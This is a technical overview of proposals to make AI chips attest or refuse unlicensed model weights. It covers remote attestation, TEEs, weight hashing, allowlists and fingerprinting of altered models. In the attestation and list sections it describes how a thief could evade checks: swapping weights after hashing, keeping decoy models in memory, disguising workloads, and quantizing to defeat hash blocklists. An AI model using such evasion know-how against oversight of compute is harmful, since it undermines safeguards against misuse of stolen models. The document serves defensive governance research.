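# Hardware attestation to limit hosted AI chips to licensed model weights

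## Stolen models, rented chips and what attestation means

Hardware attestation for licensed weights is a proposed safeguard against the use of stolen AI models. The AI chips in a data center would either report which model they are running, in a form outsiders can check, or block unapproved models. The proposals target thieves who have copied a valuable model but cannot buy enough advanced chips to run it, and so rent them from a data center in another country. Nobody has built a complete system, but companies already sell some of the parts for other purposes, and researchers have designed more of them on paper. The idea of a chip that blocks unlicensed models appears mostly in short sketches and forum posts.

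### What a thief has, and what is missing

The model behind a chatbot consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a much shorter program that combines them with the user's text. Training produces the weights. Hundreds or thousands of accelerators (AI chips such as NVIDIA's H100, built for the arithmetic of neural networks) process large datasets for weeks or months, adjusting the weights a little at each step. During inference, chips use the finished weights to compute an answer to the user's text.

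Someone who steals a model's weights gets the model without paying to train it. RAND, an American research institute, warned in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* that a thief would gain a "nearly unrestrained ability" to abuse the stolen weights. The developer's monitoring runs on the developer's servers, so it doesn't cover a stolen copy, and the thief can cheaply remove the refusals trained into the weights. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, cite researchers who removed the safety features of Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one graphics processor and $200.

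A weight file does nothing until a chip runs it. *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) puts the largest models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters. At one byte each, a trillion parameters fill a terabyte, more than a single accelerator's memory holds, so the model has to be split across several chips. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge them too immature for inference at this scale. The weights therefore sit unencrypted in the memory of somebody's chips while the model runs.

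How much hardware a thief needs depends on how they plan to use the stolen model. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, notes that inference requires far less communication between chips than training does, and that people could run a copied model on consumer graphics cards. Controls on data-center chips are therefore very unlikely to prevent someone from running a single copy for private use. Running thousands of copies at once, for hacking or a commercial service, takes much more hardware. Export controls make the necessary chips hard to buy in some countries, but Sastry and colleagues list the known ways around them: smuggling, chips that fall outside the rules, and cloud access. Attestation of licensed weights is aimed at cloud access.

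### An ordinary rental

The host is the company that operates the data center and physically holds the chips. The renter is the customer who runs work on them remotely. In infrastructure as a service, the host supplies virtual machines (simulated computers that share a physical server), accelerators, private networks and storage, and the renter installs everything else, including the model. Some hosts also run models themselves and sell the outputs. Those hosts know which models they are running, so a thief would rent machines through infrastructure as a service instead.

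Hosts that bill by the chip-hour already keep usage records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists what they collect: hardware configuration, chip-hours, accelerator types, how the chips connect, power draw and bandwidth use. Software trained on such signals has recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model architectures, though nobody has tested it systematically against renters who disguise their work. Network traffic can also suggest that a cluster is serving a model to customers, because such a cluster constantly exchanges data with the internet. From these signals, a host could work out that a customer is serving a large model on a few dozen chips, but not whose model it is.

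The host could, in principle, look at what its customers are running. Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll (2026) explain in *Hardware-Enabled Security*, a draft report from the US standards agency NIST, that customers' data are usually encrypted in storage and in transit, but the machine decrypts them for processing, and the host's privileged software may then be able to reach them. Hosts have good commercial reasons to leave the data alone, because customers want assurance that a cloud provider is not stealing their work. A host that did look would find blocks of numbers and very low-level instructions, not labelled with an owner's name.

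Ansari lists refusing to deploy unlicensed models among the controls cloud companies can apply today. This works when the host is willing and can tell one model from another. But even a willing host has little information for identifying a model stored as an unlabeled file on a machine the renter controls.

### How a server proves what it started

Attestation is a way to get better evidence from the machine. Suppose a translation bureau in Oslo rents a server in Singapore. Before sending confidential documents, the bureau wants to know that the server has started the bureau's own program and not an altered copy that leaks the documents.

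Attestation needs two tools from cryptography, hash functions and digital signatures. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file that matches it. With SHA-256, a common hash function, "hello" gives a string that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key signs a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature was made for that message with the matching private key.

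The chipmaker puts a private key into the server's hardware at the factory and issues a certificate, itself a signed statement, that the matching public key belongs to a genuine device. This protected key, together with the first trusted code that runs when the machine powers on, forms the hardware root of trust. The exchange then goes as follows:

1. The bureau computes the hash of its program, and sends the server a random number that it has never used before.
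2. Trusted code on the server has already hashed the program before starting it and stored the result where the program cannot rewrite it. This stored hash is a measurement.
3. The hardware signs the measurement together with the random number, and the server returns the signed statement with the chipmaker's certificate.
4. The bureau checks the certificate, the signature, the random number (a replayed old statement would carry an old number) and the measurement.
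5. If everything matches, the bureau sends its documents. Otherwise it keeps them.

This is remote attestation, and the bureau is the verifier, the party that checks the statement and decides what to do about it. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, stresses that the verifier must act on the result, because a verifier that only logs results, without granting or withholding anything, has no effect on security.

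The bureau now has good evidence that a genuine device started exactly that program, but not that the program is trustworthy. The Trusted Computing Group adds that a hash is meaningful only when it can be traced to something real, such as an audit of the code. The measurement also covers only the program, which matters a great deal for stolen models. If the program opens a weight file an hour later, the measurement does not change unless something on the machine hashes that file as well.

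Attestation alone would not stop the host from reading the documents once they arrive. To prevent that, the bureau needs a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of the machine that the hardware isolates from everything else. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that even the core of the operating system cannot read a TEE's memory, that its debugging features are off, and that it can produce a signed attestation of the code inside it. Cloud companies sell this as confidential computing, and NVIDIA built support for it into the H100.

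All of this equipment was developed to protect renters from hosts. When the concern is stolen weights, the renter is the suspect, the host may be indifferent or complicit, and the verifier would be an outsider such as the model's owner or a government. Unlike the bureau in the example, a thief does not want an honest attestation, so somebody would have to make attestation a condition of using the chips. Without that condition, confidential computing helps the thief, because it hides the stolen model from a curious host just as effectively as it hides private data.

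### Binding weights to chips, and chips to weights

An owner can bind model weights to approved chips by encrypting them and controlling access to the key. Bartock and colleagues describe a working prototype in which a cloud machine receives the key to an encrypted AI model only after it passes attestation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes "model locking", in which chips would encrypt the weights during training so that only authorized chips could decrypt them. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024) explores two kinds of lock. A hard lock ties a model cryptographically to the fingerprint of specific hardware, while a soft lock only makes the model perform badly on the wrong machine.

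In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than twenty leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked two protections of this kind among the most important work in AI security. Confidential computing for components such as weights came fourth, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights came eighth.

Encryption protects a model's weights only while they stay encrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic limit their design to the inference computation, and note that an insecure backup elsewhere could defeat it. An intruder who gets an unencrypted copy, from a backup or a dishonest employee, can run it on any suitable chip, because the file is an ordinary list of numbers.

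If chips were bound to approved weights, the chip or its firmware would check any weights loaded onto it against an allowlist (the only weights that may run) or a blocklist (weights that may not). The scheme's defining feature is that this check could still work after a theft, however the weights leaked, whereas encryption no longer helps once one unencrypted copy gets out. But a thief could avoid the check by finding enough chips without it. Shavit observed in 2023 that chipmakers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many of which lacked the necessary security features and were perhaps impossible to retrofit.

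Encrypting weights and restricting chips to licensed weights therefore complement each other, and a developer would want the encryption in any case. Evidence that encryption works on today's hardware doesn't show that a chip can recognize and refuse a stolen file, even though both may rely on the same TEE and attestation.

### Where the idea came from

The idea of checking weights on the chip comes from compute governance, the study of how governments might regulate AI through the hardware it needs. Early work in the field focused on training.

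Shavit's design would let one government verify that a company or another government had not trained a forbidden model. A chip's firmware would briefly freeze the chip at random moments, copy the weights in its memory to storage and keep a hash of them. The timing has to be random because the owner could otherwise swap in weights from a permitted model just before each snapshot. Inspectors would later examine a sample of chips and require the owner to produce a training record that leads to the weights behind each hash. They would inspect the chips in person because Shavit did not think remote attestation was enough against a well-resourced owner. Someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can undermine its attestation, although most such attacks leave damage that an inspector could find.

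If each inspected chip has a chance *q* of holding an incriminating hash, then *s* inspections find at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^*s*. Shavit calculates *q* as the share of the owner's chips that took part in the training run, multiplied by the chance that a chip logged a snapshot during the period. Large runs use many chips, which raises *q* and reduces the number of inspections needed. For an owner of 100,000 chips, a 90 percent chance of catching each run within a month requires about 24,300 inspections a year for a model on the scale of GPT-3, but 771 for a run with roughly thirty times the computation.

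If a thief runs a stolen model on 16 of the same 100,000 chips, *q* is 0.00016 even if all 16 have logged the weights, and a 90 percent chance of finding one takes roughly 14,000 inspections. That is too many for a scheme against theft to depend on random visits. It would need remote reports from every chip, which Shavit was unwilling to rely on alone.

Shavit did not claim to solve theft, and put the spread of trained models outside the paper's scope. But he notes in a footnote that firmware could also take snapshots during inference, and that inspectors could check those weights in a similar way. That is close to half of the present idea. The other half is preventing a chip from running unlicensed weights, which Shavit's design does not do because its chips only keep records.

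Sastry and colleagues made the policy argument a year later. Export controls sort customers by country and company, largely because governments cannot reliably monitor what happens to chips after export. The controls therefore also shut out people with harmless or beneficial projects. Sastry and colleagues suggest that regulators could "digitize" the controls with a small co-processor on each chip. It would hold a signed certificate that the regulator renews periodically, and the chip would slow down or stop if the certificate expired. Firmware updates could change the permitted uses. Regulators could then control what a chip does as well as who gets it, wherever the chip goes, including a data center that rents it out.

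They called hardware enforcement highly speculative and unproven, and warned that attackers might take control of any remote off-switch. The certificate they describe also belongs to the chip, so licensing particular weights would be a further step.

### The nearest published proposals

Ansari's April 2026 survey sorts published ideas for governing AI through hardware into twenty mechanisms. None of them is a chip that checks weights against a license. Ansari rates using TEEs to attest what an accelerator is running, at the standard a regulator would need, as "requires R&D", meaning it is technically plausible but has no working prototype.

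*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to proposing a limit on which weights a chip can run. Its design, flexHEG, seals an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that sits between the chip and the outside world. This second processor could issue signed receipts for inference, enforce rules and require a current license before certain kinds of work. An appendix adds "irrevocably allowed workloads", in which authorities would sign a specific model with specific safeguards as safe, and chips would run it even after their license lapsed. Petrie and colleagues imagine that most inference chips might operate permanently in this restricted state, which would amount to an allowlist of weights.

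The signature would not yet stop a thief from running a stolen copy of an approved model. An exact copy has the same hash and would pass, provided the thief kept the signed safeguards in place. A license meant to stop theft would have to name the approved chips or customers as well as the weights. The appendix also considers letting small clusters run anything, and a thief's cluster might be small enough. Petrie and colleagues address theft by encrypting weights so that only chosen devices can decrypt them. They describe the mechanisms in the appendix as rough sketches and are not confident that all of them would be practical.

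Other work covers proving what chips ran, without having them refuse to run unlicensed models. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) ask how states could confirm which models, data and code ran on each other's large clusters, with security features in the chips as one of six possible layers of verification. They focus on the use of thousands of chips over many months, far more than a cautious thief would need to rent. They also list as an open problem a step that a license check depends on, locating the model in memory when the workload's author may be hiding it. In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne (2025) wants whole data centers to be able to prove to third parties what they are running, and calls the existing technologies a patchwork that lacks the standards a government would need before it could mandate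 them.

Offline licensing could disable smuggled chips, but a thief who rents a properly licensed chip could use its licensed computation to run any model, including a stolen one. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes a chip that would not work without an unused license from a regulator. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), each license would unlock a fixed amount of computation.

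Two informal posts propose both checking a model and refusing to run it if it fails the check. *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that a graphics processor should not load a model without a safety certificate. The proposal is aimed at dangerous models that anyone can download, and it leaves open who would issue certificates and how researchers would run harmless modified versions. The post reports a proof of concept, but it uses AMD's SEV-SNP, a TEE technology for the main processor rather than the accelerator. The Substack writer andrekramermsc proposes that advanced chips hash weights before running them and refuse to run any that are not public. That rule would block a stolen secret model, but it would also block every legitimate model that its owner keeps private, and a thief could satisfy it by publishing the stolen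 weights.

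## How a chip proves which weights it has loaded

A verifier needs reliable evidence of which weights a machine is running before checking them against a license. NVIDIA's GPUs can report on their own firmware and security settings, but software elsewhere on the machine has to hash the weights. The proof is therefore a chain from a key inside the chip to a hash of the model. Each link depends on a hardware signature and on something else that the verifier has to accept without proof.

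Suppose a regulator wants to know which model a renter is running on a server with an Intel processor and one NVIDIA H100.

### What the GPU reports about itself

The chain of trust starts with the GPU's private key, which NVIDIA certifies. The regulator has to assume that nobody has copied the key, because anyone with a copy could sign false reports that pass every later check.

When the GPU powers on, code fixed in the chip loads the firmware and records a hash of it, a process called measured boot. Measured boot doesn't stop any firmware from running, whereas secure boot refuses to start firmware that lacks an approved signature. Baker and colleagues note that the hardware vendor typically grants the approval. The regulator has to trust the first code in the chip because no earlier code could have measured it.

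The regulator then sends a fresh random number, called a nonce. A user's post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, describes the next steps. The GPU's driver passes the request to a processor inside the GPU, which returns a signed report of measurements. The regulator checks the GPU's certificate and the report's signature, then compares the measurements of the driver and the VBIOS (the GPU's startup firmware) with reference values. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), which describes a platform for confidential AI, every measurement in the report must match one of these values.

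A wiki page of the IETF, an internet standards body, gives examples of the reference values that NVIDIA publishes for GPU drivers, VBIOS versions, network-card firmware and switch firmware. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists results that a verifier gets back, such as the GPU's architecture, whether the report's signature is valid, and the status of the certificates behind the reference values. None of these describes a model's weights. A GPU with genuine firmware would return the same measurements whether its memory held a licensed model, a stolen one or nothing.

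The regulator depends heavily on NVIDIA, which certifies the keys, publishes the reference values, and runs a cloud service that checks a GPU's measurements against those values and signs the result. Genuine GPUs can also fail this check. NVIDIA warns that a GPU's measurements change when a repair permanently switches off faulty memory channels, and that drivers older than r550.127.05 treat the change as a mismatch. If a chip lost its license after a failed attestation, an honest renter could lose the use of a repaired GPU because of an old driver.

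### Joining the CPU's report to the GPU's

Software on the server's main processor (CPU) loads the model and tells the GPU what to compute, so a GPU report alone leaves out the part of the machine that handles the weight file. The regulator needs that software to run in a confidential virtual machine, a TEE that holds an entire operating system. Intel's technology for this is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, describe how a TDX machine produces its report:

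1. The host's software creates the virtual machine, and a trusted Intel module hashes its starting contents.
2. Software inside the virtual machine asks for a report and supplies some data to include in it, such as the regulator's nonce.
3. The CPU adds an authentication code that only it can compute, covering both the measurements and the supplied data.
4. A separate protected program checks the code and signs the report with a key that outsiders can verify. The signed version is a quote.

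The regulator now has one report from a CPU and one from a GPU, but the two chips might be in different machines. To address this, Chantasantitam and colleagues have the virtual machine and the GPU set up an encrypted session that depends on the GPU's identity. The CPU's report covers the setup of that session, so the GPU in use should be the one described in the GPU's report. They exclude physical attacks, such as swapping the GPU, and their formal proof treats the virtual machine and its GPU as a single trusted unit, which a regulator dealing with a dishonest host could not assume.

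*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a similar arrangement on the generation after the H100. The hardware encrypts the links between CPU and GPU and between GPUs, and the GPU releases its session keys only after attestation passes.

Joint attestation is already a commercial product. Intel runs a service that checks the CPU's quote, forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's service and returns one token containing both results. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel's service issues no token. Engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA are also drafting a common format for joint results on Microsoft's cloud. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) describes the format.

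### From the serving program to the weights

The CPU's quote includes a signed hash of the image the virtual machine started from. That image contains the serving program, which loads a model and answers requests. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities*, part of a reference design for protecting models, calls for fresh evidence about the CPU, the GPU, the virtual machine's image, its launch settings and the firmware. The regulator has to assume that whoever approved the serving program examined it properly, and that the program has no flaw that would let the renter run other code.

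The weights usually arrive later, as data. The serving program can hash them and put the result in the part of the quote that holds supplied data. The hardware signs this hash without checking it, so the signature proves only that a program with a known measurement supplied it. A thief could write a program that supplies the hash of a licensed model while running a stolen one. The regulator can therefore trust a weight hash only when it comes from an approved program. Renters could then no longer install whatever software they like, which is much of what infrastructure as a service offers.

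Chantasantitam and colleagues built a prototype with Intel TDX and an H100. It loads a model into the virtual machine's protected memory, hashes it, runs the requested operation and hashes the output. The quote covers these hashes, the name of the operation and the nonce. With a 15-gigabyte version of Meta's Llama 3.1, hashing took 27 seconds and producing the attestations took less than one second. A single prompt took 43 seconds, compared with 15 without the measurements. A session of 50 prompts took 256 seconds, compared with 227, because the prototype hashed the model only once. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a design that hashes the weights at startup and reuses the result for every later request.

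These are research designs, and no standard yet links a weight hash to a hardware quote. Sharif (2026) proposed a record format for doing so in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, an individual draft that expired in October 2026.

### How long a one-terabyte model takes to hash

A one-terabyte model is 67 times as large as the Llama model in that test. Spoczynski and Melara (2025) argue in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* that the usual practice of hashing on the CPU is poorly suited to such models, because the weights end up on the GPU anyway and the GPU can read its memory much faster.

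Spoczynski and Melara's design moves the hashing to the GPU. Software cuts the model into chunks, and many GPU threads hash different chunks at once. The software then hashes the chunk hashes together in pairs and repeats this until one hash remains. The final hash of this structure, called a Merkle tree, changes if any chunk changes. Spoczynski and Melara wrote the code for Intel GPUs and connected it to PyTorch, a common software library for neural networks. They list hardware attestation of the result as a future capability. It depends on an Intel technology that would extend the virtual machine's protection to the GPU. Their software speeds up hashing but can't yet prove to a distant regulator that the hashing took place.

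The paper estimates that a CPU would need 50 to 100 hours to hash 10,000 models of 50 gigabytes each (500 terabytes in total), or 6 to 12 minutes per terabyte. Elsewhere it says that models approaching a terabyte can take more than "tens of minutes", which is closer to what the Llama test implies. For GPUs, the connection and memory speeds it cites give a minimum time.

| Method | Starting figure | Time for 1 TB |
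|---|---|---|
| Hashing in the prototype of Chantasantitam and colleagues | 27 seconds for 15 GB (measured) | about 30 minutes |
| Hashing on a CPU, according to Spoczynski and Melara | 50 to 100 hours for 500 TB (estimated) | 6 to 12 minutes |
| Copying the weights to a GPU | 32 GB per second (maximum speed) | 31 seconds |
| Reading weights already in GPU memory | 3 TB per second (maximum speed) | 0.3 seconds |

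The two GPU figures leave out hashing, so the real times would be longer. But a terabyte has to be spread over several GPUs, which could reduce the times by copying and reading their shares in parallel.

In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) found that a CPU took up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters. Across several models and hash functions, their best GPU method was usually 11 to 269 times faster than a CPU. The advantage was smaller with SHA-256, because modern CPUs have special instructions for it.

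The time needed to hash a model at startup is not a serious obstacle, since even half an hour is only 0.3 percent of a week of service. The delay would matter more to a company that starts new copies of its model at short notice to meet demand.

### Swapping the weights after the check

A correct hash identifies the weights at the moment of hashing, but the machine might run different weights afterwards. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Suppose the serving program reads a licensed model from disk and hashes it, then opens the same file again to load it. Someone who controls the disk can swap in a stolen model between the two reads. The quote will then contain the licensed model's hash while the GPU runs the stolen model.

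This mistake is easy to make. Spoczynski and Melara set out to close the gap, but a sample loader in their paper hashes a file and then reads it again to load the model.

The remedy is to hash the same copy that the machine will run. Chantasantitam and colleagues' prototype reads its inputs into protected memory, where the host can't alter them, and hashes them there. If a dataset is too large for that, the prototype hashes each record as it reads it, and the researchers suggest doing the same for weights that don't fit in memory. Gan and Ghodsi hash the weights once they are in GPU memory, which leaves even less opportunity to swap them.

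These defenses protect an honest user from tampering by others. Gan and Ghodsi assume that the user running the check is honest. Chantasantitam and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the host, but that the approved software inside the virtual machine behaves as expected. A thief who rents the virtual machine starts out inside it, and if they can run their own code there, they can let the check finish and then overwrite the GPU's memory with stolen weights. To prevent this, the approved serving program would have to offer no way to change the weights after loading.

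Another option is to repeat the check. An example command in Spoczynski and Melara's paper does so every 30 seconds. Reading 80 gigabytes of GPU memory at 3 terabytes per second takes about 0.03 seconds, or 0.1 percent of that interval, though hashing would add more time. The checks would have to come at random times, as Shavit's snapshots do, so that a thief would struggle to put the licensed weights back before a check. Copying 80 gigabytes to the GPU takes at least 2.5 seconds.

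Repeated checks wouldn't catch a thief who leaves a licensed model in memory as a decoy and runs a stolen one stored elsewhere on the same chips. To catch this, the checking software has to identify the weights the chips are computing with.

### Certificates for the renter's own code

Baker and colleagues take on this problem in their plan for hardware-backed workload certificates, signed statements from the chips about how they produced their results. The renter could run their own code, with no approved serving program. The checks would instead happen in the system software underneath, meaning the firmware and operating system, and secure boot would stop the renter from replacing it. The process would go as follows:

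1. When loading a job, the renter declares whether it is training or inference, and which memory locations or data packets will hold the weights, the training data and the users' data. Loading the code counts as declaring it.
2. The system software checks the declaration by analyzing the code, the data that move through the chips, or both.
3. The system software tests whether the declared model follows the rules. In a licensing scheme, this step would compare the hash of the weights with a list.
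4. To expose undeclared jobs, each chip keeps a secure count of the certificates it has issued. The verifier can also compare the computation on the certificates with the total that the chips performed.

The system software could run the tests itself or sign a log of the data for the verifier to examine later in a TEE. Baker and colleagues cite an open-source tool that already offers a limited version of such certificates, but the version above, which would cover everything a chip does, is still an outline.

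Finding a model that the renter may be hiding, which is part of step 2, would remain an open problem even if the system software were completely trustworthy. Inspecting what enters and leaves the cluster isn't enough, because a renter could encode a model's weights inside data that look harmless. Baker and colleagues mention that training produces a recognizable pattern of data movement, because the chips repeatedly combine their results to update the weights. But a thief running a finished model wouldn't need to update its weights, so this pattern would be missing.

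The renter's code can also behave differently from one request to the next. Baker and colleagues give the example of a program that switches to a safer model when it receives safety-related questions. Similarly, a thief's program could answer a few requests with the licensed model and the rest with a stolen model that the thief has declared as ordinary user data.

They suggest several ways to narrow the room for such tricks, each with its own weaknesses:

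- The verifier could insist that programs follow a standard structure. A training program, for instance, would consist of separate functions that compute the model's error, work out how to reduce it and update the weights. The verifier could then concentrate on the few functions with enough freedom to hide something.
- An AI model could inspect the code for signs of deception.
- Programmers could prove mathematically that the code behaves as declared. This might force them to write it in restrictive ways and slow their work down.

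A licensing scheme built soon would probably have to use approved serving programs, since research prototypes of these already run on current hardware. Certificates for arbitrary code would suit renters much better, but they require solving an open problem.

### Models split over many chips

Vendors have largely extended device attestation to groups of GPUs. NVIDIA's format has one overall result and separate claims for each GPU or switch. Google Cloud accepts evidence from single GPUs or from groups of GPUs and their connecting switches. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* also covers attestation for recent network cards and the newest switches between GPUs. A sample configuration in NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* has eight GPUs in one server, all in confidential mode.

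The checks above cover devices and firmware. For the weights, Spoczynski and Melara propose that each GPU hash its own share of the model and that the software combine the results in one Merkle tree. The final hash would then depend on how the software divides the model (8 pieces would give a different hash from 16), so everyone would need to agree on a fixed division. Sharif's draft uses one hash for each layer, or successive stage, of the neural network. But serving software often splits a layer across several chips, so no single chip holds all the data needed to compute that layer's hash. The software would have to hash each layer before splitting it, or hash smaller pieces with agreed boundaries.

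The regulator also needs to know that the reported chips make up the whole cluster, since a chip outside the attestation could hold the stolen weights. Chantasantitam and colleagues designed their prototype for models that fit in one GPU's memory. They think it could extend to training across many machines, but leave open how to verify the combined result when some machines are corrupt. In *Trusted Hardware for AI Workloads*, a talk on extending TEEs to clusters of accelerators, Egan (2025) also asked security experts for help with efficient attestation, key management and secure connections between chips.

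### Fine-tuned models and other kinds of work

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model to a particular task. Changing even one weight gives the model a new hash, so a fine-tuned model no longer matches its license. Chantasantitam and colleagues solve this by attesting the fine-tuning. The quote covers the hashes of the original model, the new training data, the settings and the resulting model. A verifier who accepts the original model can follow the quotes from it to the fine-tuned version. With the Llama model, this added about half a minute to a job of four and a half hours. The prototype can also attest quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory, and this added 39 seconds to a job of about 13 minutes.

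Some fine-tuning methods leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of extra weights, called an adapter. The license check then has to cover the adapter as well as the original model, and *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* includes both in its measurement. When fine-tuning changes only some layers, a Merkle tree saves time because the software can reuse the hashes of the unchanged layers.

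Such a record works only if every step takes place on an attested machine. A model fine-tuned elsewhere has no record, and no one can tell from its hash whether it is new or an altered copy of a stolen model.

Renters also use data-center GPUs for work that involves no neural network, such as physics simulations. A simulation has no weights to declare, and a thief could present a stolen model as a simulation. Baker and colleagues list several ways to handle this work. Renters could move it to other kinds of chips, or use neural networks for the same task so that the usual checks apply. The verifier could classify a job as non-AI from its code or its data movements, or rerun randomly chosen stretches of a simulation and compare the results. If the work isn't sensitive, the renter could let the verifier look at it. If the scheme relied on approved programs, the regulator would have to approve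 simulation software too, or exempt some chips from the weight check.

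## How licensed, altered and stolen weights would be told apart

Once a verifier has a trustworthy hash of the weights on a chip, it has to compare the hash with an allowlist or a blocklist. Developers create new models every day, so many would be on neither list. An allowlist would stop these models, while a blocklist would let them run.

### Who fills each list

Under an allowlist, anyone who wants to run a model submits its hash for approval. Honest renters would do this because their work couldn't start otherwise. A stolen model would stay off the list unless the thief got it approved under a false description. The burden would fall mostly on legitimate users, since every new model would have to wait for approval.

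A blocklist spares those people but relies on developers to report stolen models, and a thief can use a model until its developer discovers and reports the theft. Developers could instead list their valuable models in advance, but each entry would need an exception for the chips on which the owner runs the model.

Cankaya's working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, includes an allowlist among the rules that rival states might agree on. Every AI system would need approval before deployment, even for internal use by its developer. Developers would also give an independent body a cryptographic commitment, such as a hash, to every intermediate version from training. The draft's blacklist covers uses, such as fraud, rather than models.

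Among chip designs, licenses for particular weights appear in Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), but only as future work.

### What a signed model proves

Software companies already publish signed lists of model hashes, though for a different purpose. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard format for them, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe how it works:

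1. The publisher's software hashes every file that belongs to the model. These can include the weights, the configuration, the datasets and the tokenizer, which cuts text into pieces that the model can process.
2. It writes the hashes into one list, the manifest, and signs the whole manifest with the publisher's private key.
3. The publisher distributes the signature in a separate file, so the model itself does not change.
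4. A user's software hashes the downloaded files again, compares the results with the manifest and checks the signature with the public key.

If the check succeeds, the user knows that the holder of that key signed exactly these files. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalog this way since March 2025.

The signature check protects users against tampered downloads. It doesn't show that the user is licensed to run the model, and an exact stolen copy passes if the thief also took the signature file. A thief could also sign the files with a new key. OMS accepts self-signed certificates, so a verifier has to decide separately whose signatures to accept.

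OMS has an optional section for custom fields, which Maruseac and colleagues say will get support in future. An authority could perhaps use it to name the approved customers or chips and the date permission ends. Something on the machine would still have to read these terms and refuse to run the model when they aren't met.

### Why exact hashes can't carry a blocklist

A hash identifies one exact file, but people routinely change models, sometimes only slightly. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) compared samples of weights from Meta's Llama 2 and Nous-Hermes, a model fine-tuned from it. It used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The two models scored 0.9998, even though their hashes have nothing in common.

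Quantization has the same effect. Bin Adil and Aamir found a similarity of 0.998 between a model from the French company Mistral and a version rounded to about four bits per weight. An unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003. A thief who rounds a stolen model just to fit it on fewer chips would also get it past a blocklist of hashes.

Hashes suit an allowlist better than a blocklist, because neither a stolen model nor an altered copy of it would be on the list. However, every legitimate variant needs its own entry. Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, listed 3,192,960 models in its *Models* catalog in late October 2026. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026) that developers have built more than 170,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen alone.

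The catalog also grew quickly, from 2.43 million to 2.96 million models in the first seven months of 2026, or about 2,500 a day, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026) from the financial news site 华尔街见闻. But 1.5 percent of the models accounted for 99.2 percent of downloads. An allowlist of about 44,000 models, a manageable number, would therefore have covered nearly all downloads.

However, downloads don't reliably show what runs on rented accelerators. A bank that fine-tunes a model on its own records would never upload the result, but its version would still need an entry on the list. A training job changes its weights at every step, so nobody could list them in advance.

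The approver would also have to decide whether to approve models that were not stolen but were altered to disable their safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that people have fine-tuned thousands of public text models specifically for this purpose. An official who adds one to a list of approved weights might seem to endorse it.

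Automatic registration would cut the work. In Sharif's draft, whoever quantizes a model signs a record containing the hashes of the original and quantized versions, the method, and the size of the rounding errors in each layer. A registry could admit the new hash if the original was already licensed. But many models would arrive without such a record. Bin Adil and Aamir cite a finding that more than 60 percent of the models on Hugging Face have no documented parent. The registry would need another way to check whether a model without a record is an altered copy of stolen weights.

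### Recognizing a model's relatives

A fingerprint is a model feature meant to survive changes to the weights. Some developers insert one as a watermark. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, point out that a watermark can't help with models released without one. They also cite a 2022 survey in which no scheme reliably survived fine-tuning and pruning (setting some of the weights to zero).

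Other fingerprints arise on their own during training. Training starts from random weights, so two models trained separately end up with very different weights even if they have the same design and training data. Fine-tuning starts from the finished weights and usually moves them only a little. Comparing two models can therefore show whether they are more alike than separately trained models ever are.

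Thakur and Khoury's test works on networks made of repeated blocks, each of which adds a correction to the data passing through it. For each block, it does the following:

1. It multiplies the block's weight matrices together, which gives a square matrix *M* with *d* rows.
2. It subtracts a pattern along the diagonal that training produces in all such networks, leaving *R* = *M* − (tr(*M*)/*d*)·*I*. Here tr(*M*) is the sum of the diagonal entries and *I* is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
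3. It computes the cosine similarity between *R* and the corresponding matrix from the other model.

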